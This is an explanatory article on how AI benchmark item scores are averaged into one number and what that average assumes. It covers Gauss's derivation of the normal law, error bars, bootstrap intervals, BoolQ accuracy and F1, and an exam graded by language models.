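# How item scores are averaged into a benchmark score, and what the average assumes

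## From item scores to one number, and what an average assumes

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks that researchers give an AI system to measure how well it performs. Some contain thirty problems and others more than ten thousand, on subjects from school arithmetic to fixing faulty software. Developers publish benchmark results when they release a model, and the European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among the tools for assessing risk.

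Most of these results reach the public as one number per system. Buran and Čadek observe in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that this number is typically a simple average across tasks, which merges easy tasks with hard ones and lucky runs with unlucky ones. The average is easy to compute but harder to interpret, because people use it for several purposes, and each purpose rests on different assumptions about the underlying scores.

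### Ten answers and their average

Take a benchmark of ten items, where an item is one question or task. A system answers all ten, and a grader gives each answer an item score: 1 if the answer matches the key, 0 if it does not. Suppose the item scores are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. The benchmark score is their average,

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i = \frac{7}{10} = 0.70,$$

where $n$ is the number of items and $x_i$ is the score on item $i$. When every item score is 0 or 1, the average equals the share of correct answers, and its usual name is accuracy. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) breaks an evaluation into selecting items, scoring the answers and aggregating the scores. Accuracy is then the special case in which the evaluator uses every item, scores each answer 0 or 1, and takes the mean.

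The three zeros may have different causes. Suppose the system said it did not know the answer to item 3, wrote 3/2 on item 7 where the key has 1.5, and got one of the two parts of item 9 right. A grader that compares text literally gives all three answers a 0. A second language model acting as judge would probably accept 3/2, which would raise the benchmark score for the same answers to 0.80. A rule that also awards half a point for half an answer would raise it to 0.85.

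Designers can choose among many ways to score an output. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) sorts them into four mechanisms. Three work on the text that the system produces, and they include having a second model judge the output and running the output to see whether it works. The fourth works on the probabilities that the system assigns to pieces of text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examined the evaluations on popular leaderboards and found only one, WildBench, that gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty, such as the admission of ignorance on item 3. In the others, "I don't know" and a confident error both add nothing to the average.

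### Evidence-Centered Benchmark Design

In *ECBD*, Liu, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) treat the step from ten item scores to one number as a design decision that needs a justification, though benchmark designers often treat it as a routine calculation. Their framework, Evidence-Centered Benchmark Design, adapts Evidence-Centered Design, a method from educational testing that Robert Mislevy and colleagues set out in 2003. An examiner can't observe a pupil's reading comprehension directly and has to infer it from answers to particular questions. Mislevy and colleagues therefore describe a test as a way of gathering evidence, and they expect its designers to explain what each part contributes.

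ECBD applies this to AI systems and divides a benchmark into five modules. The capability module specifies what the designers want to measure, such as arithmetic reasoning. The content module is the pool of available items, and the assembly module determines which of those items a system is given, here ten. The adaptation module covers how the system receives them, such as the wording of the prompt and whether it includes worked examples. The evidence module covers how the answers are turned into a measurement. Designers have to describe their choice for every module, justify it, and support the justification with theory or an experiment.

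The evidence module has two parts. Evidence extraction turns an answer into an item score, which is where the dispute over 3/2 belongs. Evidence accumulation combines the item scores into the benchmark score, in the example by averaging them. The distinction is useful because the average can be a poor summary even when the grader makes no mistakes, and a different average won't fix a grader that rejects a correct fraction.

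Liu and colleagues introduce the normal distribution when they discuss accumulation. This is the symmetric, bell-shaped distribution fully determined by its mean and standard deviation. They write that a benchmark might average its "item-level responses" if one assumes that these follow a normal distribution. Designers could then gather validity evidence by testing that assumption. Validity here means the degree to which evidence and theory support a stated interpretation of a score, a definition they take from the 2014 *Standards for educational and psychological testing*.

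The passage is two sentences long, begins with "For example" and gives no derivation or source, and it does not amount to a general claim that averaging requires normal scores. Such a requirement would rule out accuracy altogether, since a set of zeros and ones cannot form a bell curve. In the framework's twenty-question worksheet, designers are asked how their method of accumulation captures the capability and what evidence they have for that, with no mention of any distribution. As an illustration, the passage makes the more modest point, which seems right, that a method of accumulation carries assumptions and designers can test some of them. Few do, judging by the framework's three case studies (BoolQ, SuperGLUE and HELM), whose creators mostly defended their metrics and averages as standard or as following earlier work.

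### Why the mean and the normal distribution belong together

The link between averaging and the normal distribution comes from astronomy. Astronomers who measured the same position several times got slightly different readings, and they customarily took the arithmetic mean. Carl Friedrich Gauss started from this custom in his 1809 book on the motion of the heavenly bodies. Prokhorov quotes the principle in *Gauss law*: given many direct observations of one quantity, under the same conditions and with the same accuracy, the arithmetic mean is the most probable value. Gauss then asked which law of error would make this principle true.

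Let $z$ be the true value and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the observations. Let $\varphi(u)$ be the probability density of an error of size $u$, so that an observation $x_i$ has density $\varphi(x_i - z)$. If the errors are independent, the joint density of the observations is the product

$$L(z) = \varphi(x_1 - z)\,\varphi(x_2 - z)\cdots\varphi(x_n - z).$$

Gauss treated all values of $z$ as equally likely beforehand, so the most probable value is the one at which $L(z)$ is largest. Write $g(u) = \varphi'(u)/\varphi(u)$. At the maximum the derivative of $\log L(z)$ is zero, and the principle requires this to happen at the mean, whatever the observations are:

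$$g(x_1 - \bar{x}) + g(x_2 - \bar{x}) + \cdots + g(x_n - \bar{x}) = 0.$$

Now choose a convenient set of observations. Let one of them lie a distance $mN$ above the mean and let $m$ others lie a distance $N$ below it; the deviations cancel, as deviations from a mean must. The condition becomes $g(mN) + m\,g(-N) = 0$. With $m = 1$ this gives $g(-N) = -g(N)$, and putting that back in gives

$$g(mN) = m\,g(N)$$

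for every whole number $m$ and every distance $N$. A continuous function with this property is a straight line through the origin, so $g(u) = -ku$ for some constant $k$. That means $\varphi'(u) = -k\,u\,\varphi(u)$, and the solution of this equation is

$$\varphi(u) = A\,e^{-ku^2/2}.$$

The area under the curve must be finite, so $k$ must be positive, and it must equal 1, so $A = \sqrt{k/2\pi}$. This is the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/k$. Conversely, if the errors are normal, $\log L(z)$ is a constant minus a positive multiple of the sum of the squared deviations $(x_i - z)^2$. That sum is smallest when $z$ is the mean, so the mean maximizes the likelihood.

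Historians have disputed whether Gauss's argument was circular. He used the normal law to justify the method of least squares, which fits unknowns by making the sum of squared errors as small as possible, and the arithmetic mean is the simplest case of least squares. Critics object that he assumed the mean to derive the normal law, then used the normal law to justify the mean. Waterhouse, in *Gauss's first argument for least squares*, replies that such readings misunderstand how the argument is built. There is a sensible reading on which it isn't circular. Astronomers already accepted the mean for one unknown, but they had no customary rule for an orbit, which has six. Gauss worked out the error law that the mean implied, then applied that law to the harder problem.

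The starting principle remains unproved, however, and Prokhorov notes that it drew criticism several times. Gauss was not fully satisfied either. In 1823 he published a different justification, showing that least squares gives the smallest variance among all weighted sums of the observations that are correct on average. This result, now known as the Gauss–Markov theorem, requires the errors to be uncorrelated and equally variable, but they do not have to be normal.

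The 1809 derivation applies only where the error curve keeps its shape when the true value changes, as it would for a telescope reading. *On Gauss's proof of the normal law of errors* (1933) reports a practical case in which the mean is the most probable value although the normal law fails, and right-or-wrong items are another. If a system has the same chance $p$ of answering each of ten independent items correctly, the probability of a particular sequence with seven right answers and three wrong ones is $p^7(1-p)^3$. This is largest at $p = 0.7$, the mean of the item scores, and the calculation does not assume normal errors.

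### Four distributions

Gauss's observations were repeated readings of a single quantity. The ten items of a benchmark are different questions, so the meaning of "the distribution of the scores" is less obvious. In writing about evaluation, the phrase can refer to any of four things.

| Distribution | What varies | In the ten-item example |
|---|---|---|
| Item scores of one system | The item | Seven ones and three zeros |
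| Repeated answers to one item | Chance in how the system generates an answer | Item 4 comes out right in eight attempts of ten |
| Benchmark scores across systems | The system | Twenty systems score between 0.30 and 0.90 |
| Sampling distribution of the benchmark score | The whole evaluation, with new items or new answers | Fresh sets of ten items give 0.60, 0.80, 0.70 and so on |

The passage in *ECBD* about "item-level responses" is most naturally read as referring to the first row. An error bar on a benchmark score refers to the last row. The two rows can look very different, with item scores piled up at 0 and 1 and averages over many sets of items clustered around a middle value.

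Rows two and four are also easy to mix up, since repeating an evaluation can mean two things. *MARCA* (2026), a benchmark of web search in English and Portuguese, puts all its questions to a system $k$ times. It computes the average score within each run and reports the mean of those averages, $\mu$, together with their standard deviation:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{r=1}^{k}\left(\text{run average}_r - \mu\right)^2}.$$

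In the result, $\mu \pm \sigma$, the spread $\sigma$ measures how much a run's average varies when the same system answers the same questions again. This spread was small compared with the mean for many of the fourteen models in the main results. It does not measure how much the score would vary with other questions of the same kind. A system that gave identical answers every time would have an error bar of zero under this method, even on a benchmark of ten items.

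The third row depends on which systems were tested. If a leaderboard lists many strong models and a few weak ones, the distribution of benchmark scores will be lopsided, but this doesn't affect the precision of any single system's score.

### What people use an average for

An average assumes the least when it is used only to describe results. "The system got 70% of these ten items right" is an exact statement about ten answers and needs no assumption about probability. It does involve a choice of weights, which matters more when people average across benchmarks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical scheme. The developers assigned each evaluation to a category, such as safety or instruction-following, averaged the normalized scores within each category, and then averaged the categories. An evaluation that shares its category with one other counts five times as much as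 an evaluation in a category of ten. The developers also used the overall score as a target when improving their models, so the weights had some influence on the models.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compares systems by their average scores on many benchmarks, acknowledges a related problem with its own method. Splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entering both gives that benchmark roughly double weight, although no answers have changed. This effect does not depend on normality. Scores on individual questions would allow a correction, but for many benchmarks nobody has published them.

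A second use of the mean is to estimate the centre of a distribution with as little random error as possible. This is Gauss's problem, and the shape of the individual scores matters most directly here. If the observations are normally distributed, the mean is the best choice. The median (the middle value) has about 1.57 times the variance in large samples, so it needs about 157 observations to be as precise as the mean is with 100. When the distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the median can be more precise than the mean. For the double exponential distribution (two exponential curves back to back), the mean has twice the variance of the median.

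Comparing the mean and the median as estimators is fair only when both estimate the same quantity, as they do in a symmetric distribution. In the ten-item example the median is 1, which is useless as an estimate of how often the system succeeds. If a benchmark is meant to measure an expected success rate, there is good reason to use the mean, even if the item scores fail a test of normality.

Then there is the error bar. Here the quantity of interest is the standard error, the standard deviation of the sampling distribution. If the item scores are independent and each has standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error of their average is

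$$\text{SE}(\bar{x}) = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{estimated by } \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} \text{ with } s^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \bar{x})^2.$$

In the example $s$ is about 0.48 and the standard error about 0.15. To turn a standard error into an interval, analysts usually rely on the central limit theorem. For independent scores from one distribution with mean $\mu$ and finite variance $\sigma^2$, the theorem states that

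$$\frac{\bar{x} - \mu}{\sigma/\sqrt{n}} \;\longrightarrow\; N(0,1) \quad \text{as } n \to \infty,$$

where $N(0,1)$ is the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average becomes approximately normal however the individual scores are distributed. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, hence the familiar interval $\bar{x} \pm 1.96\,\text{SE}$.

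So normality applies only to the average, and only as an approximation that improves with $n$. *Normal Distribution*, a textbook chapter, plots the number of successes in 1,000 independent trials with a 90% chance of success each. Every trial is either a success or a failure, yet the plot has the bell shape that Abraham de Moivre found in the eighteenth century. With the ten items in the example, the interval runs from 0.40 to 1.00, which is too wide to be of much help, and the bell is a rough fit. For a system with a true success rate of 0.7, the chance of ten successes is 2.8%, while the chance of four or fewer, as far below the expected seven as ten is above it, is 4.7%.

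Some evaluators use a bootstrap instead of the formula. They draw $n$ items at random from the benchmark, with repeats allowed, compute the average, and do this thousands of times. They use the spread of those averages as the error bar. This method doesn't explicitly assume a bell curve, but it keeps the other assumptions, which are often more doubtful. *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026), by engineers at the job-search company Indeed, states them clearly. The inputs must be independent random draws from the distribution the evaluator cares about, and they must not be the whole of that population. If the system answers each input several times, those answers must be independent of one another given the input.

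Items that come in groups break the first condition. The UK AI Security Institute built a tool for such data called HiBayES, which fits a statistical model with levels, such as items within benchmarks, instead of using conventional tests that handle uneven numbers of items poorly. The developers of Beam used a simpler method. To compare two models, they resampled tasks 10,000 times, keeping both models' results and all repeated attempts at each task together. *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that the resulting intervals leave out variation from training the model again, systematic errors in grading, and uncertainty in the reference scores used for normalization. Adding more items would not make the intervals account for any of these.

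The most ambitious use of an average is to measure ability. A reader who goes from "70% of these items" to "fairly good at arithmetic reasoning" is using the answers to infer an ability that nobody can observe. The problem with this inference becomes clear when systems answer different items. Suppose one system gets four of five easy items right and another gets three of five hard ones. Their averages are 0.80 and 0.60, but we can't tell from these alone which system is more capable.

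*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) found that rankings by simple average become steadily less accurate as $S \times D$ increases, where $S$ is the share of missing results and $D$ is the gap in difficulty between items. If every system answers every item, $S$ is zero and this problem disappears. When results are missing, one remedy is an item response model, which estimates systems' abilities and items' difficulties together. Buran and Čadek use a model of this type.

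Even a complete table of results does not show whether the items measure arithmetic reasoning or, say, familiarity with exam wording. That is a question of validity, and the evidence for it comes largely from outside the benchmark. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, treats an ability as part of a network, in which it gets its meaning from its relations to observable measures and to the later outcomes it should predict. Validity depends on whether the relations researchers observe fit that network. Many item response models also assume that abilities are normally distributed across systems, but a bell-shaped set of item scores from one system would be no evidence for that. So although the test that *ECBD* suggests may be useful for choosing an estimator, it would do little to establish that an average measures a capability.

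### What benchmark papers report

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of current practice. It began with 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024, then narrowed them down using keywords and a language model. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the remaining papers and answered a fixed list of questions about each of 445 benchmarks.

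Most of the benchmarks (81.3%) score single answers by exact matching against a key, and 40.7% use nothing else. Partial credit appears in 20.9%, a language model as judge in 17.1% and human ratings in 13.0%. These percentages are less precise than the decimals imply, because when two reviewers independently assessed 46 papers, they agreed on the question about the scoring metric only about 55% of the time.

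It is harder to establish how the benchmarks combine their item scores. Reviewers recorded the aggregation method with good agreement (87%), but the paper does not include a tally of their answers. The annotations are public on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing data and models. The first four papers listed there cover software tests, negotiation games, logical fallacies and made-up content in generated text, and the reviewers marked every one as "Simple Mean". The negotiation games paper was the only one they noted as also reporting a variance. Four papers out of 445 are too few to show how common the plain average is, though they fit the general impression that it is the default.

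The finding that attracted most attention was that only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), the press release for the review, concluded that reported differences between systems could be due to chance. The warning is fair, but a missing test does not show that a difference is accidental, and a ten-point gap on a benchmark with thousands of items rarely is. *BetterBench* (2024), an earlier and much smaller assessment, examined 24 benchmarks and also found that most did not report the statistical significance of their results. Both surveys predate the newest practice, and the review by Bean and colleagues leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

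In the same review, only 17.1% of the benchmarks drew any of their items at random from a defined set of possible tasks, and 7.0% relied on random sampling alone. Most of the others chose items by rule, by design or because the data were at hand. An author can still compute the standard error, $s/\sqrt{n}$, for such a benchmark, but has to justify separately which wider population of items the result would apply to.

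## BoolQ: averaging answers that are right or wrong

BoolQ is a benchmark of yes/no questions drawn from a population that is unusually easy to identify. *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) took the questions from anonymized Google searches that began with a word such as "did", "is" or "can" and returned a Wikipedia article among the first five results. Annotators then discarded unclear questions, looked in the article for a passage that answered the question, and marked the answer as yes or no. One item asks whether a hurricane has ever hit the UK and comes with a passage on the Great Storm of 1987. A system reads the question and the passage, and the correct answer is "yes".

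BoolQ has about 16,000 questions. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) lists 9,427 for training, 3,270 for development (checking a system while building it) and 3,245 for the final test. The right answer is "yes" for 62.3% of the training questions.

The benchmark score is accuracy, the percentage of questions answered correctly. For example, a score of exactly 80% on the development questions means 2,616 right answers and 654 wrong ones. The best system that Clark and colleagues trained in 2019, a version of the language model BERT, scored 82.2% on the development questions and 80.4% on the test questions.

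### Why these benchmarks use accuracy

Liu and colleagues applied their ECBD worksheet to BoolQ and to two larger benchmarks that reuse it, SuperGLUE and HELM. SuperGLUE combines eight language-understanding tasks, and HELM combined fifteen existing datasets when it first appeared in 2022. All three score each answer with automatic metrics, then combine the item scores by averaging or with functions such as F1 (explained below). The designers appealed to standard practice or earlier work but otherwise rarely discussed whether these methods capture the capability they wanted to measure.

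This is somewhat harsh on SuperGLUE, whose designers give some reasons for their choices. They added F1 to accuracy for one task because its answers are unevenly distributed. They also admit that they weighted the eight tasks equally because they lacked a fair criterion for weighting them. The smallest task has 146 test questions and BoolQ has 3,245, so with equal weights, one answer in the smallest task moves the overall score about as much as 22 answers in BoolQ. Liu and colleagues relied only on the published papers, and the designers may have had reasons they didn't publish.

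For BoolQ alone, following precedent and averaging the scores was probably sensible, because the average of right-or-wrong scores is the success rate. The lack of information about how questions were selected matters more for interpreting that rate. The BoolQ paper does not explain how the test questions were chosen, and HELM uses at most 1,000 questions from each dataset without describing how it selects them, which makes it harder to know which population the score represents.

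### What a normality test would find

If an evaluator followed the example in *ECBD* and tested BoolQ's item scores for normality, the test would reject normality given enough items. Each score is zero or one, so the scores cannot be normally distributed, though a test on only a handful of items might miss this.

A stronger point is that the rejection carries no information beyond the accuracy. Raising 0 or 1 to any power leaves it unchanged, so for every $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$

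$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i = \bar{x}.$$

The average squared score, the average cubed score and so on all equal the accuracy. The histogram has only two bars, and the height of one determines the height of the other, so the accuracy determines the variance, $\bar{x}(1-\bar{x})$, as well as the skewness and every other feature of the histogram.

The Jarque–Bera test, a common normality test, combines the skewness $S$ and the excess kurtosis $K$ (a measure of how heavy the tails are compared with a normal distribution) into the statistic $\frac{n}{6}\left(S^2 + \frac{K^2}{4}\right)$. It rejects normality at the usual 5% level when this exceeds about 6. When answers are scored as right or wrong, the statistic depends only on the accuracy and the number of items $n$. Any system that answers 80% of the 3,270 questions correctly has $S = -1.5$ and $K = 0.25$,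 which gives a statistic of about 1,235, whichever questions it missed.

Any problem with the average must therefore come from which items the system missed and how those items are related. Of the 3,270 development questions, 2,033 have the answer "yes" and 1,237 have the answer "no". A balanced system might get 1,626 of the "yes" questions and 990 of the "no" questions right, about 80% of each. A yes-prone system might get every "yes" question right but only 583 of the "no" questions. Both would score 1 on 2,616 questions and 0 on 654, so their histograms would be identical, even though the yes-prone system gets more than half of the "no" questions wrong. Errors that come in groups, for instance on questions about one article, would also leave the histogram unchanged, but they would make the score less precise.

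### The error bar on 80%

If the questions are independent, the standard error follows directly from the accuracy:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\bar{x}(1-\bar{x})}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{3270}} \approx 0.0070.$$

The standard error is 0.7 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.4 points, on each side of the 80% accuracy, from 78.6% to 81.4%. With HELM's limit of 1,000 questions, the same accuracy would have an interval of plus or minus 2.5 points.

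The interval is only as good as the normal approximation behind it. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, consider the approximation appropriate for benchmarks with thousands of items, though their paper is a warning against using it on small ones. The Berry–Esseen theorem gives a definite bound. For independent scores $X_1, \dots, X_n$ from one distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it states that

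$$\sup_{x}\left|P\!\left(\frac{\bar{X}-\mu}{\sigma/\sqrt{n}} \le x\right) - \Phi(x)\right| \le \frac{C\rho}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{E|X_1-\mu|^3}{\sigma^3}.$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $x$, and $C$ is a constant that is the same for all distributions. The left side is the largest possible error from using the normal distribution to approximate a cumulative probability.

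For right-or-wrong scores $\rho$ is easy to work out. Let $p$ be the chance of a right answer and $q = 1-p$. A score lies $q$ above the mean with probability $p$ and $p$ below it with probability $q$, so the average cubed distance is $pq^3 + qp^3 = pq(p^2+q^2)$. Dividing by $\sigma^3 = (pq)^{3/2}$ gives

$$\rho = \frac{p^2+q^2}{\sqrt{pq}} = \frac{0.64+0.04}{0.4} = 1.7.$$

*The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True* (He and Cheng, 2026) uses $C = 0.469$, the best general value, for every sample size. With this value, the bound is $0.469 \times 1.7/\sqrt{3270} \approx 0.014$. If the normal curve gives a 2.5% chance that the score falls below some value, the true chance is between about 1.1% and 3.9%.

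For right-or-wrong scores, $C$ can be slightly smaller. Esseen showed in 1956 that $C$ cannot be smaller than about 0.4097, and J. Schulz proved in 2016 that this value is enough for variables with only two possible values. Zolotukhin, Nagaev and Chebotarev (2018), in *On a bound of the absolute constant in the Berry–Esseen inequality*, used a supercomputer to check the same value for up to 500,000 right-or-wrong scores. Using 0.4097 lowers the bound for BoolQ to 0.012. A proof by He and Cheng shows that 0.4097 also works for all other distributions, but only for samples larger than about $2e^{10^{17}}$, which no benchmark will reach.

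The actual error is slightly smaller still, about 0.010. Most of it arises because the score moves in steps of one question, while the normal curve is smooth. A system with a true success rate of 80% has about a 94.8% chance of scoring within 1.96 standard errors of that rate, so the interval's coverage is close to the intended 95%.

The approximation is worse for systems that make very few mistakes. At 99% correct, $\rho$ is about 9.9 and the bound for the same 3,270 questions rises to 0.07. Even a benchmark with thousands of questions can therefore be too small for the usual interval when systems answer nearly all of them correctly.

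The 0.7-point standard error applies to one system chosen in advance, so even a perfect normal approximation would not account for how researchers chose the system whose score they report. Clark and colleagues trained five versions of each system in their final comparison, differing only in their random starting point, and reported the one with the best development score. All four systems scored between 1.4 and 2.8 points lower on the test questions than on the development questions, while the score for always answering "yes" barely changed. The test questions may be slightly harder, but picking the best of five also favours versions that were lucky on the development questions.

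### The same debate in public health

Biostatisticians have dealt with the same confusion about normality. *The Importance of the Normality Assumption in Large Public Health Data Sets* (Lumley, Diehr and colleagues, 2002) explains that the t-test, which compares two averages, and linear regression do not require normally distributed data in large samples, because of the central limit theorem. It calls the belief that both methods require normal data widespread but incorrect. Normal data make these methods optimal by several mathematical criteria at once, which is why they have a place in textbooks.

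They tested this on the medical costs of 6,918 people in a Washington State insurance programme. Annual outpatient costs ranged from $0 to $22,452, with a mean of $389 and a standard deviation of $895. They treated these people as the whole population, drew 1,000 random samples of each of several sizes, and counted how often a 95% interval contained the true mean. It did so in 88.5% of samples of about 65 people and 94.9% of samples of about 650. BoolQ's item scores are much less skewed than these costs (an absolute skewness of 1.5, against 8.8), and BoolQ has five times as many items as the larger samples had people.

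Lumley and colleagues also advise against formal normality tests, because the tests often miss departures from normality in small samples, where the shape of the data matters, and detect them reliably only in large samples, where it hardly does. BoolQ is an extreme case, since a test is certain to reject normality even though the interval is fine.

Their main caveat is that the mean may not measure what researchers want to know. They describe a study of asthma patients in which those on steroids had lower average costs but significantly higher costs according to a rank-based test. The average is the right summary for someone who has to pay the total bill, but someone interested in a typical patient may prefer another.

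The median of right-or-wrong scores shows only whether most answers are right, so an evaluator who wants a different summary has to group or weight the items differently, for example by reporting separate scores for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no".

### What 80% means when most answers are "yes"

A program that answers "yes" to everything, without reading anything, scores 62.2% on the development questions. A score of 80% is about 25 standard errors above this, so chance can't explain the difference. But the program already gets nearly two-thirds of the questions right, and 80% covers only

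$$\frac{80.0-62.2}{100-62.2} \approx 47\%$$

of the distance from there to a perfect score. The baseline also varies between datasets. In QuAC, another collection of questions about passages, 80% of the yes/no questions have the answer "yes", so the same score would show no reading ability at all.

A system can also beat the majority answer without seeing both the question and the passage. Clark and colleagues reached 64.5% by training BERT on only the questions, and 66.7% by training it on only the passages. Some features of the passages evidently correlate with "yes" answers. As a baseline for testing whether a system can compare a question with a passage, 66.7% is arguably fairer than the 62.2% from always giving the majority answer.

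The top of the scale is less certain than the bottom. Three of the authors relabelled 110 random questions and agreed on a best answer for each. The original annotations matched these answers 90% of the time. Of the eleven mismatches, six were debatable and five were plain errors. The paper gives 90% as human accuracy, but the same annotations serve as the answer key, so the figure also estimates how often the key is right. A system scoring well above 90% may be reproducing some of the annotators' mistakes.

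The 90% human accuracy was measured on only 110 questions, so its 95% interval is about plus or minus 5.6 points, four times as wide as the interval around the system's score. A score of 80% could therefore be anywhere from about half to four-fifths of the way from the majority answer's accuracy to human accuracy. Wang and colleagues paid crowd workers to answer a sample of the test questions and got a similar estimate of human accuracy, 89.0%.

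### F1 scores and the bootstrap

Uneven answers are the usual reason for reporting an F1 score. The calculation treats one answer as the "positive" class. Precision is the share of the system's positive answers that are correct, recall is the share of truly positive items that it finds, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

$TP$ counts the positives found, $FP$ the false alarms and $FN$ the positives missed.

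SuperGLUE uses both accuracy and F1 for CommitmentBank, a task with three possible answers and 250 test items. A model that always gives the most common answer is right 48.4% of the time. Its precision for that answer is 0.484 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.652. Its F1 for each of the other two answers is 0, so the average across the three is 0.217. The task score is the average of accuracy and F1, so this model scores about 35 out of 100.

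BoolQ's official metric is accuracy, but applying F1 to the two imaginary systems shows how the measures differ.

| | Always "yes" | Balanced system | Yes-prone system |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" questions right, of 2,033 | 2,033 | 1,626 | 2,033 |
| "No" questions right, of 1,237 | 0 | 990 | 583 |
| Accuracy | 62.2% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| F1 with "yes" as positive | 0.767 | 0.833 | 0.861 |
| F1 with "no" as positive | 0 | 0.752 | 0.641 |
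| Average of the two F1 scores | 0.383 | 0.792 | 0.751 |

The balanced and yes-prone systems have the same number of ones and zeros, but their F1 scores differ, and which one scores higher depends on which class is treated as positive. F1 therefore can't be an average of right-or-wrong item scores. How much one answer contributes to F1 depends on all the others, because the system's answers determine the denominator. Items that the system correctly labels as negative do not enter the formula.

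The standard error for a proportion therefore doesn't apply to F1. For the yes-prone system's F1 of 0.641 on "no" questions, $\sqrt{\bar{x}(1-\bar{x})/n}$ gives a standard error of 0.8 points. The delta method, which approximates the F1 formula by a straight line near the observed counts, gives 1.3 points. Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021) used the delta method to derive confidence intervals for tasks with several possible answers in *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores*. *A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis* instead models the positives found and the false alarms as two independent binomial counts and derives the distribution of F1 from them.

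The bootstrap gives an interval for F1 without a special formula. For CommitmentBank, an evaluator would resample the 250 items, keeping each item's correct answer paired with the system's answer, and recompute F1 from the new counts each time. After 1,000 rounds, the 25th and 975th of the sorted results mark the ends of a 95% interval. *RDMA* (2025), on finding rare diseases in health records, uses this procedure but resamples whole documents, adding up their counts in each sample before computing F1.

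The basic bootstrap can be unreliable in small samples. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, simulated several types of interval for proportions such as recall and found the basic bootstrap among the least accurate, particularly when performance was high. One reason is that a system with no errors in the original sample has none in any resample either, so the interval has zero width. Anglin's remedy is to add a few invented observations to each of the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives before resampling. This allows for errors that the system might make but that a small sample happened not to contain.

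Two other SuperGLUE tasks, MultiRC and ReCoRD, report F1 scores, but their standard errors need to be estimated differently. In MultiRC, a system marks each of several possible answers to a question as true or false, and F1 is computed from all these judgements together. Answers to the same question are related, so an evaluator should resample whole questions. In ReCoRD, F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct answer. Each question therefore has its own item score between 0 and 1, the task score is the average of these, and the usual standard error $s/\sqrt{n}$ applies.

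## An exam marked with partial credit: testing item scores for normality

Each BoolQ item scores 0 or 1, so the scores can't follow a bell curve and there is no need to test them for normality. The test becomes useful with partial credit. If a grader can award any share of the available points, the item scores could cluster around a middle value and thin out on both sides, and the mean would then also describe a typical answer.

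For *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models*, Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues (2026) collected marks of this kind on 1,200 answers by second-year computer engineering students in an operating systems exam. Its 16 exercises asked for short typed commands, such as one to copy a file or change who may read it, and each was worth between 0.25 and 1.25 points. Three instructors independently marked every answer, using a rubric that listed accepted solutions and the deductions for common mistakes. Four language models then marked the same answers, once with the rubric and once without.

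The students wrote the answers and the models only marked them, so the study does not measure how well the models know Linux. But the marks have the same form as item scores in any benchmark with partial credit.

### Where the marks fall

To compare exercises worth different numbers of marks, Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues divided each mark by the maximum for its exercise and sorted the results into ten bins. In the instructors' histogram, the bottom bin (below 10%) holds 334 answers and the top bin (90% and above) holds 521. The bins starting at 50% and 60% hold 133 and 73, and the other six hold 139 in total. Most answers in the end bins got exactly zero or full marks. Each instructor gave between 338 and 357 zeros and between 550 and 571 full marks. The end bins hold slightly fewer answers than these counts, probably because the histogram combines the three instructors' marks.

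These counts give an estimated average item score of about 0.58 if the bottom bin is treated as zeros, the top bin as full marks, the 50% bin as half marks, and the rest as bin midpoints. Hardly any answer earned 58% of its points. Only 11% of the answers are in the bin that contains this value, and many of those probably got exactly half, since the rubric gave partial credit for a sound idea with faulty syntax. It is more informative to report that 28% of the answers earned little or nothing, 43% earned at least nine-tenths of their points, and 29% fell in between.

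The students' final grades look different from the scores on individual answers, because each grade adds up the scores from many exercises. Only 5.3% of the students reached 9 out of 10, although 43% of the answers reached 90%.

The models' marks also pile up at the two ends, but to different degrees. The table shows the results with the rubric.

| Marker | Answers in bottom bin | Answers in top bin | Share in these two bins | Mean final grade (of 10) |
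|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructors | 334 | 521 | 71% | 5.41 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 330 | 487 | 68% | 5.39 |
| GLM 5 | 319 | 425 | 62% | 5.00 |
| GPT 5.2 | 223 | 441 | 55% | 5.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 239 | 381 | 52% | 5.05 |

GPT 5.2 and the instructors gave almost the same mean grade, but GPT 5.2 put 45% of the answers in the middle bins, compared with 29% for the instructors. Without the rubric, GPT 5.2 put 58% there. All three sets of grades were for the same answers, so the shape of the distribution depends partly on the marker.

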